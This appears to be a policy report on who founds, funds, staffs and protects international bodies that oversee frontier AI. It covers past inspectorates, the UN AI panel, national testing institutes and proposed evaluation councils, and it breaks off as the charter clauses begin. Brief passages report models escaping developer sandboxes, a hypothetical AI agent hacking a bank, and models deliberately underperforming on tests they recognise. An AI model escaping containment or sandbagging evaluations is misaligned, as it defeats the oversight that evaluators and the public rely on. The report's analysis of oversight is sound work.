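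### Money, staff and end dates

| Question | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC | North Korea panel | Monitoring team | World Bank panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head or members? | Secretary-General | Secretary-General, with the Council's approval | Secretary-General, after consulting the sanctions committee | Participating governments | Executive directors, from the president's nominees |
| Who pays? | Mostly governments, later also Iraqi oil revenue | Iraqi oil revenue | UN regular budget | Participating governments | World Bank |
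| Who employs the staff? | Mostly governments | Mostly the UN | UN, as consultants | Participating governments | World Bank |
| Who controls information and publication? | Inspectors had a right of entry and reported to the Council | Inspectors had a right of entry and reported to the Council | States chose what to provide, and any Council member could delay a report | Participating governments | The panel sees all relevant Bank records, and the Bank publishes after the directors' discussion |
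| Can the mandate lapse? | No, the Council had to end it | No, the Council had to end it | Yes, every year | No UN mandate to renew | No, the directors have to end it |

Secure funding did not determine how long these bodies lasted. The North Korea panel closed even though compulsory UN dues funded it, while oil money kept UNMOVIC open after its work had stopped. Staff contracts mattered more than funding for credibility, since reports of spying damaged UNSCOM's reputation and its good technical work could not restore it.

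The end date mattered most where one government had a veto. UNMOVIC had no end date, so closing it required a resolution, and Russia's power to block one kept it open until 2007. The North Korea panel needed a resolution to continue past its end date, and Russia's veto closed it in 2024. At the World Bank, no single government can veto an ordinary decision of the executive directors, so a member that wanted to close the Panel would need allies whether or not the mandate had an end date. The Financial Action Task Force had an expiry date for thirty years, and no member used it to shut the body down.

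One argument for mandates that expire is that they force governments to consider whether a body is still useful, and UNMOVIC's last four years show what can happen when governments don't. But a founding resolution could require regular reviews and still let the mandate continue unless a majority votes to end it. The Council used a similar device in its 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear agreement, which allowed the old sanctions to return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would help to restore them. The sanctions returned in September 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections.

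### The most that a resolution can do

The Security Council backed the bodies for Iraq and North Korea with its binding powers, which come from the UN Charter. It could order Iraq to admit inspectors and every UN member to enforce sanctions. Iraq had also just lost a war, could not sell its oil freely and faced further attack. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* calls the inspection regime unique. Even so, Iraq kept the inspectors out for almost four years, and North Korea never let the Panel in.

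A body founded by the General Assembly or a summit would start with much less authority, because it could not order a government to admit inspectors. The two Council cases are therefore a reasonable upper limit on what a supervisor founded by resolution can get from an unwilling government. A willing government might cooperate more fully than Iraq ever did, but it could withdraw its consent.

The limit is on a body's power over governments, not on how long it can last. The World Bank's Inspection Panel cannot order a government to do anything, yet it has operated for more than thirty years, far longer than either inspectorate in Iraq. It mainly investigates the Bank itself, which created it and whose staff must answer its questions. Its success is therefore a poor guide to how a supervisor would fare with a government or firm that does not have to answer.

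## The United Nations AI panel and the network of government AI testers

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The panel reviews existing research on AI, and no government or firm has to answer its questions. Several governments run institutes that test AI models directly, often before release, but only when the developers agree to provide them.

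### The five questions

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel issues one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and can also issue briefs on particular topics. Military AI is outside its mandate. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others where the panel presents its report.

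The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also has no treaty of its own, but it gives governments a much larger role:

| Question | AI panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members or leaders? | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Member governments elect the leading scientists, who choose the authors |
| Who pays? | The UN "within existing resources", plus voluntary donors | Mostly governments, through voluntary contributions |
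| Who employs the staff? | Several UN bodies | Mainly the World Meteorological Organization |
| Who controls information and publication? | The panel publishes its own findings but cannot demand documents or models | Scientists write the reports, and governments approve the summaries |
| Who can end or change the mandate? | The General Assembly | Its two parent organisations |

No single government can choose or reject a member of the AI panel. Members have the UN status of "experts on mission", and each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). But the resolution has no rules on dismissal or second terms. A member who wants three more years will probably need the Secretary-General to list them again, and will need votes from governments that have read the panel's reports.

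The panel's best protection is control over its own reports. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The resolution gives nobody the job of approving the reports, but it does not guarantee that they will stay free from review or approval, and the Assembly could change the arrangement with another resolution.

The panel's main weakness is its limited access to information. It can consult outside experts informally, but it has to work from existing research, and much of the research on the newest models comes from the firms that build them. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel, said at a United Nations briefing that only developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, and that everyone else gets what the developers choose to share.

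The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The members' terms run until February 2029. Because the resolution sets no end date, the AI panel should continue without a renewal vote, unlike the UN's North Korea panel. An opponent could still argue that the wording calls for a new decision. The panel's supporters would then need a majority, which they had in 2026.

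### What changed in the negotiations

Governments settled some of these rules late. Two earlier drafts, the UN General Assembly's second revision and its fourth revision of July 2025, differ from the final text in several places:

| Subject | Second revision | Fourth revision | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Required | Required |
| Nominations by governments | "Due consideration" | No mention | "Due consideration" |
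| Limits on membership | None | Two members per affiliation, and no UN employees | The same, plus two members per nationality |
| Voluntary contributions | No duty to publish them | Public | Public |
| The eighty-second session | Assembly "shall" review the panel | Assembly "may" decide on its continuation | Assembly "may" decide on its continuation |

Compulsory disclosure was an improvement, but the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the declarations. It also doesn't name anyone who can exclude a candidate because of a conflict. The second revision also covered "potential and perceived" conflicts, but the later texts left those words out.

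The return of government nominations reflects a dispute between richer and poorer countries. Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link through which to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The bloc got the larger role it wanted in nominations, but instead of a guiding body, governments got the right to question the panel's chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year.

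### The vote and the members

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. The UN agencies for telecommunications and for education and science reviewed the candidates with the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then sent the General Assembly a list of 40 names.

The Assembly appointed all 40 members on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that she also criticised the "nontransparent way" in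 which the UN had chosen the members. The UN had published its criteria, but these alone don't explain why it chose these 40 candidates over more than 2,500 others.

The United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote six months earlier. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that on the same day it cast the only vote against another text, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, so it was willing to stand alone. Whatever changed its approach, its opposition in February could not stop the panel. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

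Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against him separately.

Members' ties to industry are the other source of dispute. By Oweke's count, four members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, some of which face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. The limit of two members per affiliation keeps one company from dominating the panel but doesn't cap the industry's total number of seats. The nationality limit doesn't cap it either, since it applies regardless of employer. Both Americans on the panel are university professors, one of them retired, so the four members from American firms must all count under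 other nationalities.

The panel has good reason to include some people from industry. Few academics have trained a frontier model, and a panel without that experience could easily misjudge what the models can do. The four members from industry can't outvote the other thirty-six, but the panel works by broad consensus, so a small group may be able to soften a sentence that its employers dislike. Clear rules on when a member must step aside would reduce this risk.

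The founding resolution doesn't contain such rules. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on a full set of principles and settled for a vague text. The chairs therefore had to work out how the panel would choose evidence, review drafts and settle disagreements. On the day of the vote, the British delegate urged the members to agree on these procedures and publish them.

### Staff and money

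According to Oweke, governments did not want to put the panel's secretariat in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. They knew that UN bodies compete for AI mandates and donors, and preferred to draw on a wider group of agencies. The Secretary-General nevertheless chose the head of that office, Amandeep Gill, to coordinate the secretariat. The panel's first report lists 21 secretariat staff, nine of whom, including Gill, are from his office.

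The secretariat has one useful safeguard. The three people from the United Nations University who helped to draft and edit the report answered to the panel on content, and the university was only their administrative employer. A similar rule for the nine rapporteurs, who came from UN agencies with their own AI programmes, would have made their separation from those agencies clearer.

The resolution asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources and mandates". In February 2026 a journalist asked how an organisation running out of money could do that. Guterres replied that there would be many ways to find funding (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). By July the panel had four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. The secretariat acknowledged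 that the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them.

The panel depends on voluntary contributions. None of the three governments has an obvious reason to punish it, but if one stopped paying, the panel would have few others to turn to.

### The first report

The members first met on 3 March 2026. They elected Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, as co-chairs. After more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person, they published a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva five days later. Ressa said they had written it in about a month and a half.

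The report warns that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. It also finds that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that institutions for independent assessment are still "embryonic".

At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role and would politicise its work. Outside the panel, however, he was among about 400 scientists who signed a letter in October calling for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems with advanced hacking skills, Reuters reported. Panel members serve as individuals, so he was free to sign,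 but a government that dislikes the panel's next report could use the letter to question his impartiality.

Much of The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* covered the gap in computing power and what it means for countries such as India. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) were more critical in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They noted that the panel had named its donors but had not published the amounts or conditions of their donations, or its members' interests. They also objected that the panel's report criticises developers for assessing their own systems but relies on developers' test results for many of its claims about capabilities.

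Tucker and colleagues say they have no evidence that anyone has captured the panel, and one of them sat on the UN advisory body that proposed it. They object that outsiders have to take its independence on trust. The panel could quickly answer part of this objection by publishing its procedures and its members' declarations. Its reliance on evidence from developers is harder to fix, because it cannot produce better evidence itself.

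They also accuse the panel of smoothing over disagreement. The report represents a "broad consensus" that doesn't require each member to endorse every point, and readers can't tell which points were contested. Ressa described the text as the minimum that all the members agreed on. A report written that way may leave out a well-founded warning because a few members doubt it. Tucker and colleagues suspect a different bias, because the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some prominent members. The panel hasn't published its procedures, so outsiders can't tell how it chose its priorities.

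### What the climate and biodiversity panels do differently

People often compare the AI panel with the IPCC, as the United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes. Another precedent is the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments founded without a treaty in 2012. The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of member governments that decides the rules of procedure. Governments help define the questions, and they comment on drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. Scientists assess the evidence and write the full reports.

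Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which gives them a chance to remove facts they find inconvenient. In 2014, for example, they cut graphs from the summary of a report on reducing emissions. The graphs, which grouped countries' emissions by income, stayed in the full report. Bengio cited political wrangling over these summaries as a reason for separating the AI panel's science from policy.

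Approval also takes time. An IPCC cycle lasts six or seven years, and IPBES assessments take about three. On the IPCC's timetable, a report begun when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would still be unfinished. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took about four months from its first meeting to its first report. Even so, Ressa said that figures from May already felt old by July. The panel's next annual report is due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

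Governments approve IPCC summaries sentence by sentence. This causes delay, but a government that has accepted the findings can't easily dismiss them in the next negotiation. No government has committed itself to the AI panel's report in this way, and the United States objected to the panel before it had written anything.

However, in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave both the IPCC and IPBES, even though earlier American delegations had helped approve their summaries. Line-by-line approval seems to help most with governments that are reluctant but still want to take part.

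Governments could have chosen a middle course. During the negotiations, Morse, Trager and Lall tried to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Their submission, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed an advisory council of 40 states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. The council would have given governments a permanent place in the panel's work, and probably more reason to defend its reports. It would also have let them delay or weaken findings about AI programmes they were funding.

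For AI, speed probably matters more than formal approval, since an agreed description of models that nobody uses any more would be little help. But skipping formal approval makes careful outside review more important, and writing a text in six weeks leaves little time for it. The panel could ask governments and scientists for public comments on its drafts without giving either the power to approve the final text.

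### The network of government testers

Unlike the panel, which has no laboratory, the national AI institutes test models themselves. In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement in Seoul promising to cooperate on the science of AI safety. That November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their non-binding mission statement covered shared research, testing and guidance.

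The network took its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025, after two leading members had dropped the word "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* describes. The network has no permanent secretariat of its own. The United States chaired it at first, and Britain later took over as coordinator.

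Before the San Francisco meeting, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model to see whether different institutes would get comparable results. They found that small differences in method could affect the outcome. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. This work could make national test results more credible abroad, because a finding is more convincing if a second institute can reproduce it.

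Llama 3.1 was an easy choice for a joint test because anyone could download it from Meta. The most capable models are usually available only through their developers, so testers need permission to examine one before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute early access, but only through non-binding memoranda, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). The institute's successor also relies on voluntary agreements.

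Like the Basel Committee, the network is made up of national agencies, but it does much less. Its members have not promised to adopt common standards, and they do not grade one another.

### How Britain lost and regained access

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests leading models. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had judged them secure. Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

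The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October, Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* relayed a newspaper report that American developers could again share models early. Neither the White House nor the two firms had yet confirmed it. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, also credited talks around a summit with King Charles III. When Bloomberg asked whether the change would last, he said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

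The British institute had much the same money, staff and mandate throughout, so this is another case in which a powerful government changed its position while the body's own rules stayed the same. The institute needed consent from both the developer and the developer's government, and the government could overrule the developer. Reuters described the American instruction as a request, but the firms had good reason to comply because, as Tucker and colleagues recount, a US export-control order in June had forced Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide for 18 days.

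A reasonable argument for the American position is that every extra organisation holding an unreleased model is another place it could be stolen from, and that a government may want to check a dangerous model before a foreign agency does. But the same argument would let the government with the most developers decide which foreign testers may examine those developers' models.

A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate, but it couldn't force an American firm to break an American order, because the firm could delay its British launch instead. Smaller members of the network would have even less leverage, since most developers could afford to stay out of their markets.

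### A voluntary accord and a treaty organisation

The American government has also asked developers to arrange their own oversight. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Reuters notes that the accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism.

Press reports of the signing gave little detail about who would choose the auditors, what they could inspect or whether they would publish anything. These details matter more than whether the auditors are called "outside". Companies usually choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires the audit and penalises false accounts. Under the accord, an AI firm that disliked its auditor could apparently replace it or stop taking part without breaking any law. The accord could still be useful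 if it gives outsiders their first regular view of the firms' internal controls.

China took a different approach by proposing a World AI Cooperation Organisation. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones. The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai.

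The agreement can bind only the states that join it. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the United States did not sign. By contrast, the Assembly created the UN panel for all its members and appointed 40 experts over American objections.

Governments agreed in September 2024 to create a UN panel and took 17 months to appoint its members. China took about a year to get from proposing a new organisation to a signed text, so the UN resolution was not obviously quicker. China says the organisation's purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance. If its members promise only to cooperate, its staff will have no more right to examine a model than the UN panel has.

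## Proposals for an international body to oversee the evaluation of frontier AI

No international body can require a developer to submit a frontier model for testing. In the autumn of 2026, presidents, scientists and the UN Secretary-General called for some form of international oversight. They described in some detail what an oversight body should do, but said much less about who would found it, pay for it or protect its staff.

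### Four calls in three months

In an interview in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, explained why he was acting on AI. He argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability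 threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra precautions.

The Call's first signatories were 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, and that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds. The Call does not specify a founding instrument, a funding source or a rule for appointments.

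Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But that agency has a treaty as its constitution, and its inspectors work under further agreements with states. They also measure uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and can be weighed. An AI evaluator has to find out what a model can do, and may miss an ability that a better test would reveal.

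On 13 October more than 400 scientists from 34 countries published a narrower proposal with three recommendations, quoted in RTTNews' *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026). Developers should by default keep models with advanced hacking skills on computers with no outside connection. An international body should standardise safer ways of connecting these models. Developers should also have to report every case in which a model gets out of its test environment, and the body would eventually publish these reports.

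Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the letter, compared the idea to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. In Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026), he adds that countries can share incident reports without adopting the same regulations. This makes a registry easier to agree on than a common test for safe models. The comparison is weak in one respect, because many people notice when an airliner crashes, but a laboratory may be the only one to know when a model escapes. Compulsory reporting therefore needs a law with penalties for failing to report, which the letter cannot create.

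France's president, Emmanuel Macron, then gathered about 50 participants in Paris and online on 9 November, as NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reports. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the 20 initial signatories of the resulting Paris Call: the leaders of six countries, the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil society groups. They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and a system for sharing early warnings. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers also promised to disclose known risks, and a public directory would collect non-sensitive evaluation results. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties.

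Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to develop it within a year and put credible, independent oversight in place. WAM (2026) reports that he ruled out a single model for every country and asked for assessments that countries could compare. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

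| Proposal | What it would create | Founding instrument | Protection for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland–Norway Call | An institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states | Left to UN members | Independent evaluators with "sufficient access" |
| Scientists' letter | A body for containment standards and a registry of failures | Left open | Eventual publication of incidents |
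| Paris Call | A common evaluation framework and early warnings | A joint declaration | Independent assessments and a public directory |
| Guterres at Bridgetown | A risk management framework with oversight | Negotiations among UN members | Oversight that is "independent" and "credible" |

Everyone wants independent evaluation, and the word costs little until somebody has to decide who appoints the evaluators.

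### A stability board for AI

Canada offered a more definite model, the Financial Stability Board. Prime Minister Mark Carney, who once chaired it, said in September that a similar board for AI safety would make sense. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with other Group of Seven ministers, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board had not launched by 22 September.

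A communiqué would be enough to found such a board, as it was for the original. But the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee get results because their members are central banks and regulators that can give orders to banks in their own countries. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, argues that AI has no equivalent authorities. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those that exist cannot investigate or punish companies. The European Union comes closest, since its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Most other governments would have to send a diplomat, or a scientist from a testing institute with no power over developers.

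In August 2026, Bailey (2026), the current chair of the Financial Stability Board, pointed to the same gap in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. He warned that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing the development and release of frontier AI models, as Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială avansată amenință stabilitatea financiară globală, avertizează șeful Băncii Angliei* reports. A stability board for AI might therefore have to start by pressing its own members to set up national regulators.

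Solomon's board would also evaluate models before release, whereas the Financial Stability Board leaves the examination of banks to national supervisors. This work would require engineers, secure computers and the developers' cooperation, so the Financial Stability Board is a useful precedent for setting up Solomon's board but offers very little guidance on its daily work.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows the content of banking rules instead. Macroprudential regulation tries to protect the whole financial system, not just individual banks, because many banks can get into trouble at once. Mehta's design covers models that laboratories use internally. Laboratories, outside researchers and government testers would report dangerous findings to a national clearinghouse, which would pass them to expert groups with responses prepared in advance. The design also sets "buffers",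 such as network isolation, slower deployment and extra audits, that increase with the risk.

The size of a buffer depends on three measures. The first estimates how much damage a misbehaving model *m* could do:

ECAR(*m*) = *C*(*m*) × *A*(*m*) × *R*(*m*)

Here *C* is the effective computing power used in training. *A* is the model's autonomy, from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system seen so far. *R* is the share of users and other systems the model could reach and affect, on a similar scale. A model with *C* = 100, *A* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.5 scores 40. If the laboratory isolates it so that *R* drops to 0.01, its score falls to 0.8. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value of *R* for very capable models, so that a model in a sandbox does not count as harmless. In 2026, models got out of sandboxes that their developers had trusted, which supports this precaution.

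The second measure counts hours of testing, weighted by how independent the testers are and how much access they have. Full access to a model's internals has a weight of 1, while ordinary access through an interface has a weight of 0.2, so a thousand hours of fully independent testing through an interface would count as 200. Mehta calls these weights placeholders, but the principle is useful because a developer that gives outside testers little access would have to accept tighter restrictions, which gives it a reason to grant more. The third measure scores how consistently a model keeps to its safety rules under pressure.

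The buffers would also tighten when capabilities surge across the industry, much as Basel III lets regulators demand more capital during a lending boom. Mehta would detect a surge mainly from growth in the damage measure across leading laboratories. But autonomy is scored relative to the most autonomous system, so if every laboratory's models became twice as autonomous, each would keep the same value of *A* and the main measure would not reflect the change. Regulators would have to detect it using the further inputs Mehta adds, which are dangerous-capability tests and benchmark trends.

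Under the Basel rules, a bank's capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, including causes nobody foresaw. The design lacks a safeguard this simple, because hours of testing give no protection if the evaluators tested for the wrong thing. Mehta also cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. Network isolation is the closest counterpart to capital, because it limits the damage even when the evaluators are mistaken.

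The design would begin as a voluntary American pilot. Mehta acknowledges that neither of the two agencies he suggests can currently compel reports. Other countries would run their own clearinghouses with the same reporting form. An international body would then only need to maintain the form and compare the results, which a charter could easily cover.

### Lists and certificates

A body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force would evaluate how well countries supervise their developers and list the countries that do it badly. The Task Force's lists work because banks abroad react to them. In AI, cloud companies, insurers and business customers could react by refusing to deal with developers from listed countries.

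They would have less reason to, however, because several of the largest cloud companies develop frontier models themselves or have invested in firms that do. The countries that matter most are the United States and China, and the Task Force has never put a Group of Seven country on its grey list. Lists would probably work better against small countries that offered to host laboratories without any rules. Such a country could lose access to cloud services and customers, and its government could do little to retaliate.

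In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a related scheme, in which an International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, rather than firms or models, for meeting international oversight standards. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Each government would supervise its own laboratories, so the organisation would not need to visit every one.

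The scheme borrows from aviation and shipping as well as from the Task Force. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee airlines, and the United States does not let an airline add American routes if its home regulator falls short of the organisation's standards. The rule is enforceable because aircraft have to land, and a government can easily see where they came from. Certification would be harder to enforce for goods made with the help of AI, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a car part. It would be easier to enforce for AI services, because a company has to sell access to its model and collect payment.

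AI does have something like landing rights, but the exporting government currently controls them. After American export controls shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026, OpenAI came under pressure and had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). Group of Seven leaders responded by discussing a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries and companies use advanced American models, as iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* explains. Such a scheme could reward countries for good oversight or, just as easily, for political loyalty.

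Buyers could also set conditions. Macron said in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that developers should have to agree to the Paris principles before they gain access to markets. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted every sale to include the buyer's right to switch a model off. Barbados is too small to insist on this alone. A developer would find it hard to give up sales to a group that included the European Union, though businesses in the group would lose the best models while the dispute lasted.

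### Treaty, charter or neither

Campaigners for a treaty argue that scrutiny of AI requires binding legal obligations. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), an appeal for international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, argues that separate national efforts cannot manage a technology that crosses borders and that only an international agreement can. A treaty could bind rivals at the same time. A developer has little reason to hold back a model for testing while its competitor releases one, and the United States has little reason to admit foreign evaluators if China can refuse them. Britain's institute lost its access to new American models in September without anyone breaking a legal obligation, which supports the campaigners' argument.

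But a treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States voted against a UN panel that can't even demand documents, and Narcity reports that Donald Trump has called the demands for regulation a conspiracy. A treaty made under these conditions would either exclude the country with the most leading AI developers or impose few obligations on it.

The Red Lines campaign also allows for other steps before a binding treaty. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) describes its suggested path: governments draft the red lines, scientists publish standards that others can verify, international forums endorse them, and treaty negotiations come last. The campaign wanted governments to agree on the red lines by the end of 2026. Five weeks before that date, at Bridgetown, Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussions on his framework.

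Supporters of starting with a resolution or a charter say that treaties take too long. The former OECD official in IPS Journal recalls that in a crisis governments first decided what a new body had to do and then gave it a budget. Her examples are the International Energy Agency, the Financial Action Task Force and a group that negotiated a minimum corporate tax of 15%. The Task Force supports her argument well, but the tax agreement is weaker support because, by her own account, it unravelled when Trump withdrew the United States.

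The International Energy Agency in fact had a treaty, which sixteen countries signed in November 1974, thirteen months after the oil embargo began. They applied it provisionally while their parliaments considered ratification. A treaty can therefore be quick if the governments involved are few enough and frightened enough. Countries could also apply an AI agreement provisionally, if their constitutions allow it.

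Another risk is that a weak body founded by charter will satisfy governments and remove the pressure for a strong one. Few of the informal organisations that Vabulas and Snidal traced ever gained a treaty, so founders who want one later should not expect it to follow automatically. This doesn't prove that starting informally makes a treaty less likely, because most of the organisations without one probably never needed it.

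A third group sees no need for a new international body. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, says politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years while the companies carry on, and that the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He expects the threat of prison or fines in the billions to end reckless behaviour quickly. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue systems.

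Spielkamp is right that national law is faster, and any international evaluator would need national law anyway. Virkkunen's claim is harder to accept because, as Mehta points out, tools that a laboratory uses only internally and never intends to sell are largely outside any formal regime, including the AI Act. Several of the worst failures of 2026 happened during internal testing. Virkkunen's own president, Ursula von der Leyen, had also signed the Finland–Norway Call less than three weeks earlier.

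Liability also works only if the victim's government can make the developer pay. In Bridgetown, an interviewer asked Mottley whether a laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She said yes, but a court in Barbados would struggle to collect from a California company with no property on the island.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign the scientists' letter, regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. His view partly matches the letter, which is quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* as describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". This does not count against a registry, because aviation investigators also spend much of their time on engineering failures, which is why their reports are useful to other airlines.

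Others would leave oversight to industry commitments such as the White House accord. Some of the companies have asked for more. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Supporting a body that does not yet exist requires nothing of a company, so this support means little until whoever sets up the body asks the company to sign an agreement.

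It seems better to start with a charter than a treaty, because willing governments can adopt a charter without waiting for the United States or China. They should also pass national laws and aim for a treaty later.

### A charter for an evaluation council

Suppose that the governments behind the Finland–Norway Call decided to found an evaluation council by charter. Five clauses could protect its independence:

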